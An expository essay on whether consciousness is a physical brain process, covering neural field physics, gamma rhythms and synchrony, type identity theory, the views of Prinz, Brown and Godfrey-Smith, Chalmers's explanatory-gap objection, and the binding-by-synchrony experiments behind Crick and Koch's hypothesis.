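# Brain Rhythms, Synchronous Firing and Electromagnetic Fields as the Physical Basis of Consciousness

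## What are brain rhythms, synchronous firing and the brain's electromagnetic field?

Several theories of consciousness tie experience to a physical process in the brain rather than to the computation the brain performs, but they differ on which process. Around 1990, neuroscientists became interested in rhythmic electrical activity near 40 cycles per second (40 hertz, or Hz) and in neurons that fire in sync. The molecular geneticist Johnjoe McFadden and the neurophysiologist Susan Pockett later proposed, separately, that experience belongs to the brain's electromagnetic field. The philosophers Jesse Prinz, Richard Brown and Peter Godfrey-Smith have taken seriously the idea that the brain's rhythms, or its physical make-up more broadly, matter to experience in their own right. If any theory of this kind is true, a conventional computer chip could run a program that reproduces all the brain's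 relevant changes of state and still feel nothing.

In this debate, consciousness means experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap* (Hales and Ericson, 2022) uses the phrase "what it is like to be us". Consciousness is different from wakefulness, since dreamers have experiences while asleep. It is also different from intelligence, since a program might play excellent chess without experiencing anything, and a newborn baby probably feels a good deal while solving no problems.

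Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs it. A computation is a set of states and rules for moving between them. The rules also cover what the system would have done with other inputs, so merely replaying one stretch of brain activity does not count as performing the computation. On this view, a state is pain because of what causes it, which other states follow it and what behaviour results. Voltages and chemicals matter only because brains happen to use them to perform the computation.

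Multiple realizability is the claim that the same mental state can occur in different materials. For example, an octopus's nervous system is organized very differently from a human's, but many people find it plausible that both can be in pain. Computational functionalism implies multiple realizability, provided that something other than a neuron can carry out the computation. However, multiple realizability does not imply computational functionalism. Someone could believe that experience is a pattern in an electromagnetic field, and that human brains, octopus brains and some unusual machine could all generate that pattern, but that the computation without the field would not be enough for experience.

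### From one membrane to a field

A neuron's membrane separates two salty fluids, and at rest the inside is about 60 to 70 millivolts (mV, thousandths of a volt) negative relative to the outside. This difference is the membrane voltage. Other neurons change it through synapses, junctions where one cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the next. At an excitatory synapse, positive ions flow in and the voltage moves towards zero. At an inhibitory synapse, the channels mostly admit negative chloride ions, which hold the voltage down. The cell combines input from hundreds to tens of thousands of synapses. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell produces a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse lasting under 2 milliseconds that travels along its output fibre (the axon) to synapses on other cells. According to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, a spike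 measures tens of millivolts inside the cell but only tens to hundreds of microvolts (millionths of a volt) in the fluid next to it.

The field comes from that small signal outside the cell. When positive ions enter a cell at an excitatory synapse, they leave the surrounding fluid at a spot physiologists call a sink. Because current has to flow in a loop, an equal current flows back out elsewhere along the cell, at a source. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012), in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, trace the recorded signals to these currents. Synapses usually contribute most, but all membrane currents contribute, including those of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

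The physics of a single source is short. Suppose a current I enters uniform tissue at a point. It spreads evenly over spheres of area 4πr², so at distance r the current through each square metre is I/(4πr²). Ohm's law turns this into an electric field of I/(4πσr²), where σ is the conductivity of the tissue. Adding up the field from far away to the point of measurement gives the potential:

V = I/(4πσr)

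The potential V is a single number at each point, in volts. The electric field is how steeply the potential falls, in volts per metre, and it points in the direction of the steepest fall. The potentials of multiple sources add, and so do their fields, with a sink counting as a source of negative current. A source and a sink close together therefore nearly cancel at a distance, and the potential of such a pair (a dipole) falls off as 1/r², instead of 1/r as for a single source.

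*A neurophysiological basis for aperiodic EEG and the background spectral trend* (Brake, Duc and colleagues, 2024) simulates neurons in which a representative excitatory synapse passes about 40 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere) at its peak. With a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, a typical value for brain tissue, the formula gives a tenth of a microvolt at a distance of a tenth of a millimetre. The return current reduces this further, so a measurable signal needs a great many synapses.

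A large field also requires the cells to line up. Pyramidal cells, the most common neurons of the cortex, have a long main dendrite (an input branch), and these dendrites stand parallel to one another, so their dipoles point the same way and add. The currents of a cell whose dendrites spread equally in all directions can cancel almost completely outside the cell. Timing matters too, as Buzsáki and colleagues show with the cerebellum, the densely folded structure at the back of the brain. It is as orderly as any tissue in the brain, but it generates only very small fields because its cells work locally and do not act together in large numbers. When an outside influence forces them into synchrony, large signals can appear. Spikes involve the strongest currents but contribute rather little to the slower part of the signal, because they are so short that spikes in neighbouring cells seldom overlap.

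The resulting voltage has different names depending on where the electrode is. A fine electrode inside the brain records the local field potential. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex record the electrocorticogram, and electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram (EEG), which blurs together activity from at least 10 square centimetres of cortex. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* puts the local field potential at about ten times the size of the scalp signal. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field of the same currents from outside the head. This field has a strength of 10 to 1,000 femtotesla, many millions of times weaker than the Earth's.

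The name "local field potential" is misleading, as Buzsáki and colleagues admit, because it refers to a potential and not a field. Hales and Pockett (2014), in *The relationship between local field potentials (LFPs) and the electromagnetic fields*, stress that the recording is a measurement that originates in two underlying fields, one electric and one magnetic. The distinction matters for any theory that identifies experience with the field, since nobody has recorded the whole field of a living brain. Inferring the sources from the recording is even harder, because quite different arrangements of current can produce the same voltage at the electrode. *Local Field Potentials*, a critical review, adds that the amplitude of the recording is a poor guide to the size of the synaptic currents behind it, partly because standard equipment filters out the steady component.

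### The bands, and how a circuit produces gamma

Analysts sort the repeating rises and falls of voltage in these recordings into frequency bands, whose edges vary from author to author. Brake and colleagues take delta as 0.5 to 3 Hz, and theta conventionally runs from about 4 to 8 Hz. *What Are Gamma Waves (And How Are They Relevant to Clinical Psychiatry)?* (Rocks, Sharpley and colleagues, 2025) places alpha at 8 to 13 Hz, beta at 13 to 30 Hz and gamma at 30 to 200 Hz, whereas *Mechanisms of Gamma Oscillations* (Buzsáki and Wang, 2012) ends gamma at 90 Hz. Herbert Jasper and Howard Andrews introduced the term "gamma waves" in 1938 for rhythms of 35 to 45 Hz, and a 1955 paper called the same rhythm the 40-Hz oscillation. The slower rhythms of sleep depend in part on two-way circuits between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, while gamma can arise within a small patch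 of cortex.

Power generally falls as frequency rises, so gamma is faint. Dendrites damp fast changes, and a 25-millisecond gamma cycle leaves little time to recruit distant cells.

The standard account of how a gamma rhythm arises needs two kinds of cell. Pyramidal cells excite their targets. Basket cells are fast-firing inhibitory neurons whose axons wrap around the cell bodies of many pyramidal cells. The cycle runs like this:

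1. Input drives a group of pyramidal cells towards threshold, and some of them fire at about the same time.
2. Their spikes excite the basket cells, which fire roughly 5 milliseconds later.
3. The basket cells inhibit the whole group of pyramidal cells at once, and the group falls silent.
4. The inhibition wears off over the next ten or twenty milliseconds. Because it began everywhere together it also ends everywhere together, and the cells that still have strong input fire again as a group.

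At 40 Hz one round takes 25 milliseconds. Stronger input or shorter delays speed it up.

There is good evidence that basket cells help generate gamma rhythms. Buzsáki and Wang report an experiment on anaesthetised mice in which researchers made either the fast-firing inhibitory cells or the pyramidal cells sensitive to light. Flashes at 40 Hz induced a gamma rhythm when they drove the inhibitory cells but not when they drove the pyramidal cells. Flashes at 8 Hz induced a rhythm only when they drove the pyramidal cells. In other mice, weakening the excitation that reaches the inhibitory cells made gamma oscillations smaller, as the four steps predict. A network of inhibitory cells can also oscillate without pyramidal cells if something keeps it active, because each volley of inhibition silences the network's cells and then wears off in all of them at about the same time. It is still unclear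 which of the two mechanisms dominates in a living brain, and Buzsáki and Wang suspect a mixture.

Gamma comes in short bursts of varying frequency. Single pyramidal cells fire irregularly, taking part in some cycles and missing others, so the rhythm is clearer in the group than in any one cell. It may still affect the cells downstream. In recordings from rat hippocampus that Buzsáki and Wang describe, the best time window for predicting when a neuron would fire from the firing of its neighbours was typically 23 milliseconds, close to one gamma cycle. A receiving neuron adds up its inputs over about that length of time, so spikes within one cycle can act on it as a single event. *Over and above frequency (2023)*, a review of the field, concludes that it remains unclear whether gamma has a causal role in the brain or simply accompanies an active circuit.

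### Power, synchrony and field strength

Much of the argument about consciousness and brain rhythms depends on keeping three quantities apart.

Power measures the strength of a signal at one place within a band of frequencies. It is proportional to the signal's squared amplitude and is usually given in microvolts squared. High power in the gamma band does not guarantee a gamma rhythm. More spikes also raise it, as do tiny eye movements, which produce an electrical artefact in the EEG that has gamma frequencies but no periodicity. Specialists disagree about how to identify a real rhythm. Brake and colleagues would not count power as a rhythm unless the spectrum, the plot of power against frequency, shows a distinct peak. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* warns that real gamma bursts scattered over time and frequency can leave no peak. Both points seem right, so a good number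 of published "gamma" results are ambiguous about whether a rhythm was present.

Synchrony is a stable timing relation between two places. A common measure is the phase-locking value, which *Multi-Dimensional Dynamics of Human Electromagnetic Brain Activity* credits to Lachaux and colleagues. The phase of an oscillation is how far through its cycle it has got, as an angle. For each of N trials, take the phase difference Δφ between the two signals and draw an arrow of length 1 at that angle. The phase-locking value is the length of the average arrow:

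PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(i·Δφ)|

If the difference is the same on every trial, all the arrows point one way and the value is 1. If the differences are random, the arrows mostly cancel and the value is close to 0. With 100 trials, chance alone gives a value of about 0.1. Amplitude does not enter the formula, so two very weak rhythms can have a value of 1. The shared difference need not be zero, so two areas that are always exactly half a cycle apart are perfectly phase-locked.

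Gamma power can also rise and fall together in two areas with no fixed phase relation between them, for instance because a slower theta rhythm governs both. Buzsáki and Wang treat this as a separate kind of coupling. Volume conduction, the passive spread of current through tissue, can carry one source's signal to two electrodes and make them look synchronous. *Frequency Dependence of Signal Power and Spatial Reach* finds that at low frequencies this can happen with electrodes a millimetre apart. Gamma synchrony between the two hemispheres disappears after surgeons sever the fibres that join them, as expected if it depends on signals along axons and not on passive spread.

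Field strength is the size of the electric field at a point, in volts per metre. It depends on how large the nearby currents are, which way the neurons producing them point, how far away those neurons are and how closely their currents are synchronized. The field may in turn affect the neurons within it, an influence called ephaptic coupling.

### Why synchrony and field strength usually go together

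If 10,000 sources of equal size oscillate at the same frequency, and each contributes 1 unit at a given point in the tissue, the total there depends on their phases. If they are all in phase, the total has an amplitude of 10,000 units. If their phases are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum behaves like a walk of 10,000 steps of length 1, each in a random direction. The squared distance from the start is the sum of the squared steps plus a cross term for every pair of steps. The cross terms average to zero, so the squared distance averages 10,000 and the typical distance is about 100. The sources use the same energy in both cases, but the total is about 100 times larger when they are in phase.

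Real neurons lie between these extremes. Brake and colleagues give the general rule for N sources, each with power s² and an average correlation ρ between pairs:

total power = N·s² + N(N−1)·ρ·s²

With N at 10,000 and s at 1, a correlation of 0 gives an amplitude of 100 and a correlation of 1 gives 10,000, as before. A correlation of 0.01 gives about 1,005, roughly ten times the uncorrelated amplitude. The second term grows with the square of N, so in a large population it is much larger than the first even when the correlation is very weak.

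The same rule determines whether a scalp EEG can be detected. Brake and colleagues simulated a cortex of 16 billion neurons with uncorrelated activity and found no realistic settings that produced a detectable signal. The simulated signal fell about four orders of magnitude short of real recordings. A correlation of 0.06 to 0.12 between the dipoles of neighbouring cells, fading over some millimetres, would be enough to close the gap. The correlation did not have to be rhythmic, since a simulated network in which spikes set off further spikes in irregular cascades also produced it. These results come from simulations of simplified neurons, but they are evidence against reading every EEG signal as a sign of oscillation.

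Strong synchrony does not always produce a strong field, however. Two equal populations locked half a cycle apart have a phase-locking value of 1, but their contributions cancel at a point midway between them. Two areas on opposite sides of the brain may oscillate exactly in step while each adds almost nothing to the field around the other. Within a patch of cortex, though, the cells are parallel and close together, so more synchrony almost always means a stronger field. If local synchrony increases when a person becomes aware of something, the local field has therefore probably strengthened too, and this result alone cannot support a synchrony theory over a field theory.

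## What does it mean to say that an experience is a physical rhythm or field?

Suppose neuroscientists established that neurons in a person's visual cortex fire in step at about 40 Hz whenever that person consciously sees something red, and at no other time. Their finding would be compatible with four quite different claims:

- The rhythm accompanies the experience. A falling barometer accompanies a coming storm because low air pressure produces both, but the barometer does nothing to bring the storm about.
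- The rhythm helps cause the experience. A match can cause a fire, but so can a lightning strike, so something other than the rhythm might cause the same experience.
- The rhythm performs a function on which the experience depends. A heart keeps blood moving, but during surgery a pump can do this instead.
- The rhythm is the experience. Water is H2O, and nothing could lack H2O and still be water.

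To say that an experience is a physical rhythm or field is to say that the two are the same thing. If the experience of red is a rhythm, then a chip without that rhythm doesn't experience red, however good its software is. If the rhythm only accompanies the experience, we can't conclude anything about chips. If the rhythm causes the experience or performs a function for it, a chip might have the experience without the rhythm, unless nothing else can play the same role.

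Experiments can rule out some of these claims. If researchers stopped the rhythm, left everything else alone and found that the experience vanished, the rhythm would be more than an accompaniment. This still wouldn't show that the rhythm and the experience are identical. Stopping the heart stops the circulation, but the two are different things. Most experiments only look for a neural correlate of consciousness, which the philosopher David Chalmers, in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, explains as the neural system or systems primarily associated with conscious experience. Any of the four claims could explain such an association.

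### Type identity theory and Putnam's objection

In the 1950s, before researchers became interested in 40 Hz rhythms, the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that experiences are brain processes. Place (1956), in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, called this "a reasonable scientific hypothesis" and compared it with the hypothesis that lightning is a motion of electric charges. He conceded that someone could say without contradiction that a person has a pain while nothing is going on in his brain. He didn't think this counted against him, because the word "is" can state a discovery as well as a definition. Closer to Truth's *Place's Empirical Identity and the Phenomenological Fallacy* gives his examples. A square is an equilateral rectangle by definition, so anyone who denies it has misunderstood the words. But people had to discover that a cloud is a mass of suspended droplets,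 and someone who denies it is mistaken about clouds.

Place and Smart's view became known as type identity theory because it identifies each kind of experience, such as pain, with one kind of physical state. A weaker view is that every individual pain is some physical event. A human's pain could then be a neural event and a robot's an electronic one, so this view does not rule out consciousness in any machine. A theory that rules out conscious chips because they lack a certain rhythm needs the stronger claim about kinds, or something close to it.

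The best-known objection came from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1967. Jones and LaRock summarize it in *Are Qualia Computations or Substances?*: identifying pain with a brain event is implausible because the identity would have to hold for every species in evolutionary history. If pain is brain state B, a single octopus in pain but not in B refutes the theory. Octopuses and humans have evolved separately for more than half a billion years, so it would be surprising if their brains had ended up in the same states. Putnam concluded that pain is a function, which different materials can perform.

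This objection is very strong if B is activity in the cerebral cortex, since octopuses have no cortex. It is weaker if B is a rhythm. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, points out that bees, flies and octopuses have brain rhythms similar to ours, and that simple rhythms occur even in jellyfish-like animals. A rhythm could therefore be the common physical state that Putnam thought nobody would find. But jellyfish probably aren't conscious, so an identity theorist has to specify which rhythms are experiences.

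The objection appeals not only to animals but also to the intuition that something without neurons could be in pain. Brown (2012), in *The Brain and its States*, replies that nobody has an empirical reason to believe this, and that intuitions about conscious machines can't refute a theory about what consciousness is. This is a fair reply, but we have no empirical reason to believe the opposite either. All the creatures we are confident are conscious have neurons, but no known creature has evolved a comparably complex control system made of anything else.

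### Rhythms, fields and living membranes

Theories that tie experience to something physical can require quite different things of a machine.

The most permissive theories require only a physical rhythm, in any material. They exclude a computer that only calculates what a rhythm would do because, as Godfrey-Smith says in the 2026 essay, a program can represent oscillations without the machine itself having them. They don't exclude a network of electronic oscillators, or anything else that oscillates in the required way. Godfrey-Smith mentions that pendulum clocks can synchronize with one another, so a theory that required only synchrony would make a group of synchronized clocks a candidate for consciousness. Permissive theories also have to explain why a chip's clock signal, which is a physical rhythm too, is the wrong kind.

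Other theories require an electromagnetic field of a certain form. McFadden and Pockett hold versions of this view, and Jones and LaRock suggest that experience consists of the brain's electrochemical substances and the continuous field they create. Pockett (2023), in *What are Conscious Sensations?*, distinguishes theories on which consciousness is a process from theories on which it is a property of some thing involved in brain processes. A field is a thing in this sense, while a rhythm is something a thing does. A patch of cortex could keep its rhythm but lose most of its field if its neurons kept the timing of all their activity but pointed in random directions, because most of the field would cancel. A field requirement excludes clocks and any chip whose field has the wrong form, but it permits a metal device that generates the right field.

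The strictest requirement is a rhythm across the membranes of living cells. Brain tissue grown in a laboratory might meet it, but no machine made only of non-living parts could, even if it reproduced the brain's rhythms and fields perfectly. Weaker claims about biology are easily mistaken for this one. Saad argues in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that proposals about consciousness and biology tend not to capture a link that matters to whether AI could be conscious. He thinks the claim that would matter is that consciousness requires biological states, at least given the actual laws of nature. The claim that human experience depends on living neurons is weaker. It leaves open whether a machine could be conscious, just as the dependence of human walking on living muscle doesn't prevent robots from walking.

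### Gamma rhythms and attention

Jesse Prinz's *The Conscious Brain* (2012) makes a gamma rhythm part of a psychological theory of consciousness. As Mole (2013) explains in a review of the book, when someone looks at a cup, the brain builds many representations of it. The early ones pick out isolated edges, and the late ones describe the cup's shape abstractly, regardless of where the viewer is standing. The person consciously sees a cup with surfaces at certain distances and angles from their viewpoint, which matches neither the early nor the late representations. Prinz, following the cognitive scientist Ray Jackendoff, concludes that only representations at the intermediate level become conscious.

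Most intermediate representations may still go unnoticed, so Prinz adds attention, by which he means the process that makes a representation available to working memory (the brain's short-term store for things it is currently using). He therefore holds that consciousness arises when and only when the brain attends to intermediate representations. He calls the patterns of activity across populations of neurons that carry these representations "vectorwaves". When the neurons fire rhythmically in the gamma range, the representation becomes available to working memory.

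Prinz's theory sounds like something software could do if it is stated without the neurons, but his account of working memory blocks that reading. David Soto and colleagues showed people a tilted pattern, masked so that they were unaware of it. The participants could still use its tilt when guessing whether a second, visible pattern was tilted relative to the first. This looks like working memory without consciousness, which would refute the theory. Prinz answers that the unseen pattern was in a different store, "fragile visual short-term memory", which different interventions disrupt. Without that evidence, his answer would look like an excuse, because any unconscious use of information could be assigned to some other store. For Prinz, working memory is one specific brain system whose nature includes both its neurology and its function, and Mole quotes him as saying that "trying to decide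 which is the true essence is foolish". So a machine with a memory buffer that does the same work doesn't thereby have working memory in Prinz's sense.

It is harder to tell whether Prinz thinks that experience is the gamma activity. He denies that multiple realizability is a genuine possibility. Building on an argument by Nick Zangwill, he says that mental states in the actual world vary remarkably little in how they are realized, and that claims about other possible worlds tend to assume what they are meant to prove. He also talks of "neural essences". But he writes that the link between gamma vectorwaves and attended intermediate representations is "neither metaphysically nor nomologically necessary", which means that even the laws of nature permit exceptions. Mole concludes that Prinz is explaining how consciousness comes about in brains like ours, not what it is. He compares the statement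 that digestion is the process that makes food fit for the body to absorb with the statement that digestion happens when pancreatic enzymes act on broken-down food. The second is true of us, but another creature could digest without a pancreas. On Mole's reading, Prinz's theory is like the second statement, so it doesn't rule out a conscious chip.

Prinz could resist this, because the sentence about necessity concerns the link between the rhythm and the representations and doesn't mention experience. He could consistently hold that either could occur without the other, and that experience requires both. That would fit his refusal to choose between neurology and function, and it would mean that a chip with the representations but not the rhythm had no experience.

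### Synchrony as a way of representing

Brown is more explicit that he is offering a type identity theory. He argues that phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to have an experience, may turn out to be "patterns of synchronized neural activity in specific frequencies against a dynamically changing chemical background". The chemical background is the mixture of signalling chemicals that differs between waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep. On this proposal, the synchronized activity makes up the particular experience.

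Brown argues from two premises, not from the correlation between synchrony and experience. The first is that what it is like to see red consists in representing oneself as seeing red. This is a higher-order representation, meaning a representation of another representation, and Brown thinks it is enough for experience even when the lower-level state is missing. The second is that the brain represents things by synchronized firing. He takes this from the neuroscientist Wolf Singer and from György Buzsáki's account of memory, in which gamma activity carries the content and a slower theta rhythm acts like a broadcast frequency. The theta rhythm holds the receiving neurons just below their firing threshold so that they can "tune in" to the content. If both premises are true, experience is synchronized activity. Brown suggests that this activity probably occurs in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex,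 towards the front of the brain.

His experimental evidence mostly bears on the first premise. Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues asked people whether they had seen a striped pattern, and adjusted the contrast so that people were equally accurate at attended and unattended locations. People reported the pattern more often at the unattended locations and rated it as more visible there, although they were no better at judging its tilt. Paying participants for accuracy and giving them feedback didn't remove the effect. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, and people then reported seeing nothing while still performing very well. Both results suggest that experience can change while first-order information stays the same. Neither supports the rhythm, because behavioural reports and fMRI (which tracks slow changes in blood flow) can't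 show whether neurons were firing in step at 40 Hz.

The second premise also has a gap. Even if brains represent by synchrony and chips represent in other ways, Brown needs the further claim that experience requires the brain's way of representing to conclude that a chip has no experience. He recognizes this, and discusses the example of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek* whose "positronic" brain is organized like a human one. If engineers could build Data, Brown says, type identity theory would be false and a kind of functionalism would be true. If neurons have biological properties that matter and that nobody can reproduce artificially, then Data is merely imaginable, like a ghost. Brown treats this as an empirical question and claims only that, for all we know, his theory is right.

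### More than a hum?

Godfrey-Smith's view of rhythms grew out of a wider argument about life in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), where he argued that what a system does can be described in more or less detail. A robot and a person might both perceive and learn when described coarsely, yet differ enormously in detail. For instance, neurons change their responses just by being used, whereas engineers design computers to change as little as possible. The paper doesn't rely on brain rhythms, but his later view draws on its idea that a computer running brain-like software doesn't do the same things as a brain. He uses the same point against the thought experiment of replacing neurons with chips one by one.

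In the talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) distinguishes the cell-to-cell signalling of neurons from larger, more diffuse electrical patterns, such as the rhythmic oscillations in an EEG. These patterns depend more on ion flows that cross membranes but are too weak to trigger a spike. The spikes and the rhythms influence each other, but he thinks they are partly distinct, and he conjectures that their combination is crucial to felt experience.

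The 2026 essay carefully sets out a rival view, which many neuroscientists accept. Neurons may oscillate just because of the way cells work, and many kinds of oscillators tend to synchronize. The resulting rhythms would change with whatever important work the brain was doing, but would matter no more than the hum of an old computer. In a slightly more generous version, rhythms help the brain run, for example by keeping activity from getting out of control, but don't contribute to what anyone thinks or feels.

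Godfrey-Smith's best evidence against the hum comes from experiments in which people did better at memory tasks when an electrical device on the scalp made a slow oscillation more synchronous. If the oscillation were only a hum, synchronizing it shouldn't improve memory. But better memory is not a change in experience, and housekeeping could improve memory too, so this result doesn't rule out the second version.

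He also relies on experiments with flies. Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan found that a shape moving across a fly's view produced a brain response at 20 to 30 Hz and a slower one. Reward affected only the faster response, which was also much weaker in a sleep-like state. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues later showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, so that each produced a distinct signal in the brain. Flies normally prefer larger objects, and their brain activity mostly matched the larger object's flicker. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain, which made the smaller object attractive. The fly became more likely to attend to that object, and the brain's own beta rhythm locked to its flicker.

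This shows that rhythm and attention are closely connected in very distantly related animals. But the researchers changed what the fly cared about and the rhythm followed, which is also what we would expect if the rhythm were only a by-product of brain activity. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that changing the rhythm and seeing attention follow would be more convincing. He also reports a worry from the philosopher Ned Block, who asks why electric lights, which flicker at many frequencies and might disturb our rhythms, have no obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith agrees that this is a good question but doesn't answer it.

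He is less restrictive about machines than the phrase "biological view" suggests. He thinks that current computers lack the relevant activity whatever program they run, and that large language models also lack the point of view that comes with sensing and acting. In the talk he says that "AI systems need new hardware". The hardware he describes in the essay would have parts whose sizes and shapes affected its rhythms, and something resembling cell membranes at the nodes of its network. It might not be fully alive, and he allows in the talk that it might not be made of the same materials as us. He therefore requires more than a rhythm in any material, but does not require a rhythm in living cells.

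He also doesn't say that experience is identical to oscillations. He writes that they are "part of the story" within biological naturalism, the view that the biological details of nervous systems may matter to having a mind. As he explains it, the view is that what a system does depends on its materials, in ways that matter to having a mind. It doesn't say that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness because of their materials. His position is closest to the claim that experience depends on something rhythms do, but he adds that a conventional computer can't do it. A theory can therefore rule out conscious chips without identifying experience with anything, but it then has to show that the fine details missing from the chip matter.

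### Does an oscillation explain experience?

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, objects to the whole approach. He considers Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that oscillations at 35 to 75 Hz are the basis of consciousness, partly because they might bind an object's features together and hold them in working memory. He argues that even if all of this were true and scientists had worked out the details, they would have explained binding and storage but not why these come with any experience. Learning that oscillations carry them out doesn't tell us why, and if we already knew why, the oscillations would be "just the icing on the cake".

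Chalmers makes the same complaint about the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that contents become conscious when a global workspace broadcasts them to the rest of the mind. Software could satisfy that theory, so the complaint doesn't favour computers over rhythms. Any account of how a system performs a function leaves the same question open.

Identity theorists reply that the question "Why do the oscillations give rise to experience?" wrongly assumes that there are two things, one of which produces the other. If they are one thing, there is no production to explain. It makes sense to ask how historians know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, or why he used two names, but not why Clemens gave rise to Twain, because he didn't. In the same way, an electrical discharge doesn't produce a flash of lightning as a further event. Only someone who makes the identity claim can give this reply. If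 rhythms cause experience, or perform a function that it depends on, Chalmers's question is legitimate.

I don't think the reply settles the matter, because one can ask what entitles anyone to the identity in the first place.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers compares experience with heat. The physics of molecules entails everything heat does, such as making metals expand and spreading from one substance to another. The only thing left unexplained is the feeling of hotness, which is itself an experience. Nobody has similarly deduced from voltages what it is like to see red.

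Brown describes two ways identity theorists have justified their identities. Place and Smart accepted them because they make for the simplest theory, and treated them as facts that have no further explanation. David Lewis thought we can derive them, as we do with water. We describe water in everyday terms as the stuff that fills lakes and falls from the sky, discover that H2O fits the description, and conclude that water is H2O. Brown prefers this method because it explains why the identity holds. However, it needs an everyday description of experience that a brain state could fit, and Chalmers would say that any such description covers only what experience does. Prinz concedes that there is an explanatory gap between experience and physical descriptions.

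Godfrey-Smith tries to narrow the gap by matching the form of brain activity to the form of experience. At any moment a person has a total way of feeling, made up of whatever is at the centre of attention along with mood, energy, background sounds and bodily sensations. Large-scale brain rhythms seem to have the right form to account for this, because many influences modulate them at once. The match is suggestive and helps to explain why experience has many facets, but it leaves open why there is any experience at all. A program could also have one overall state that many inputs modulate at once, so the match gives little reason to prefer a physical rhythm to a computation.

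Simplicity also can't settle whether an experience is a rhythm. If rhythm and experience always occurred together, treating them as one thing would be simpler than treating them as two. But a computational functionalist can use the same argument to identify experience with the function that the rhythm performs. In a normal brain the rhythm and the function occur together, so both views fit the same observations. The two views differ on whether a chip that performed the function without the rhythm would have the experience.

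## Why did neuroscientists link synchronous firing to consciousness?

The link began with a puzzle about vision. Suppose a red bus drives past a parked green van. In the visual cortex, neurons in area MT respond mostly to motion, while those in area V4 respond to colour and shape. The brain therefore contains activity for red, green, bus, van, moving and still at the same time. But a green bus driving past a parked red van would produce the same six responses. Position only partly distinguishes the two scenes, because neurons in the later visual areas respond to large parts of the scene. Yet people see the redness and the movement as belonging to the bus. The binding problem is how the brain manages this and, more broadly, how features processed in different parts of the brain come together in one experience.

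Binding sometimes goes wrong. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people two digits with a few coloured letters between them. The participants had to report the digits first and the letters as a secondary task. They sometimes gave a letter the colour of its neighbour, so someone shown a blue T and a brown R might report a brown T. The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema (2023) describes this experiment in *Solving the binding problem* and shows a similar mistake by OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. It drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe when asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe.

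The brain could avoid the problem if it had a separate neuron for every combination of features, but there are too many combinations. With 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 directions of motion and 100 positions, 130 kinds of detector would cover all the features, but covering every combination would take 100,000. The brain does have some neurons like this, such as cells that respond only to red vertical lines. Evolution and practice can produce such neurons for common combinations, but people can also see objects unlike any they have seen before.

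In the 1980s the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg suggested that the brain uses timing instead. Neurons that represent features of the same object would fire at the same moments, and those for another object would fire at different moments. In the street scene, the cells for red, bus and moving might fire together, and those for green, van and still a few milliseconds later. This proposal, called binding by synchrony, requires no extra neurons and leaves each cell's firing rate free to indicate something else, such as how strongly a feature is present. The brain could also represent several objects at once, each marked by its own timing.

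### One long bar and two short ones

Experiments on cats made the proposal popular. Gray and Singer (1989), in *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex*, recorded from neurons in two early visual areas while bars of light crossed their receptive fields, the patches of the scene to which they respond. When a bar had the orientation a cell preferred, the cell's probability of firing rose and fell at about 40 Hz, closely following a rhythm in the local field potential at the same electrode.

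A rhythm at one place can't bind anything, so the more important experiment compared two places. Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues recorded from neurons about 7 millimetres apart in the cat's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Each neuron there responds only to a small part of the scene, called its receptive field. The researchers moved either one long bar across both receptive fields or a separate, shorter bar across each. The neurons oscillated at about 50 Hz, and much more closely in step when a single bar crossed both fields. The correlation therefore seemed to reflect whether the two parts of the scene belonged to one object.

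This is suggestive, but synchrony might simply depend on continuous stimulation, whether or not the brain uses it to group anything. A long bar also drives all the neurons between the two recording sites, and each of them could make its neighbours fire in step. Two separate bars leave a gap in this chain. Most of the cats were also lightly anaesthetised, so nobody knew what they were aware of, if anything. Similar oscillations occurred in alert cats, so the anaesthetic probably did not cause them.

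### Crick and Koch's hypothesis

Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch turned these results into a theory of awareness. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, argued that if the brain presents us with a single coherent scene, the neurons responsible must cooperate for a moment in some global activity. They proposed the following sequence:

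1. Neurons in many visual areas respond to the objects in view.
2. Attention selects one location, probably one that stands out from its surroundings.
3. Feedback, perhaps from the thalamus, makes the neurons that represent the features at that location fire in step. Crick and Koch called these rhythms 40 Hz oscillations, although their frequency varies.
4. The features, now bound into one object, enter working memory.
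5. The person is aware of the object. Crick and Koch called this "working awareness".

The cat experiments were relevant to the third of these steps, but no evidence showed that 40 Hz firing gets anything into working memory, the step that would connect the rhythm most directly with awareness. Crick and Koch hoped that the oscillations themselves might activate working memory, but admitted that the idea had no experimental support. They also thought the theory might explain why people can attend to only a few things at a time, since perhaps only a few distinct oscillations can coexist.

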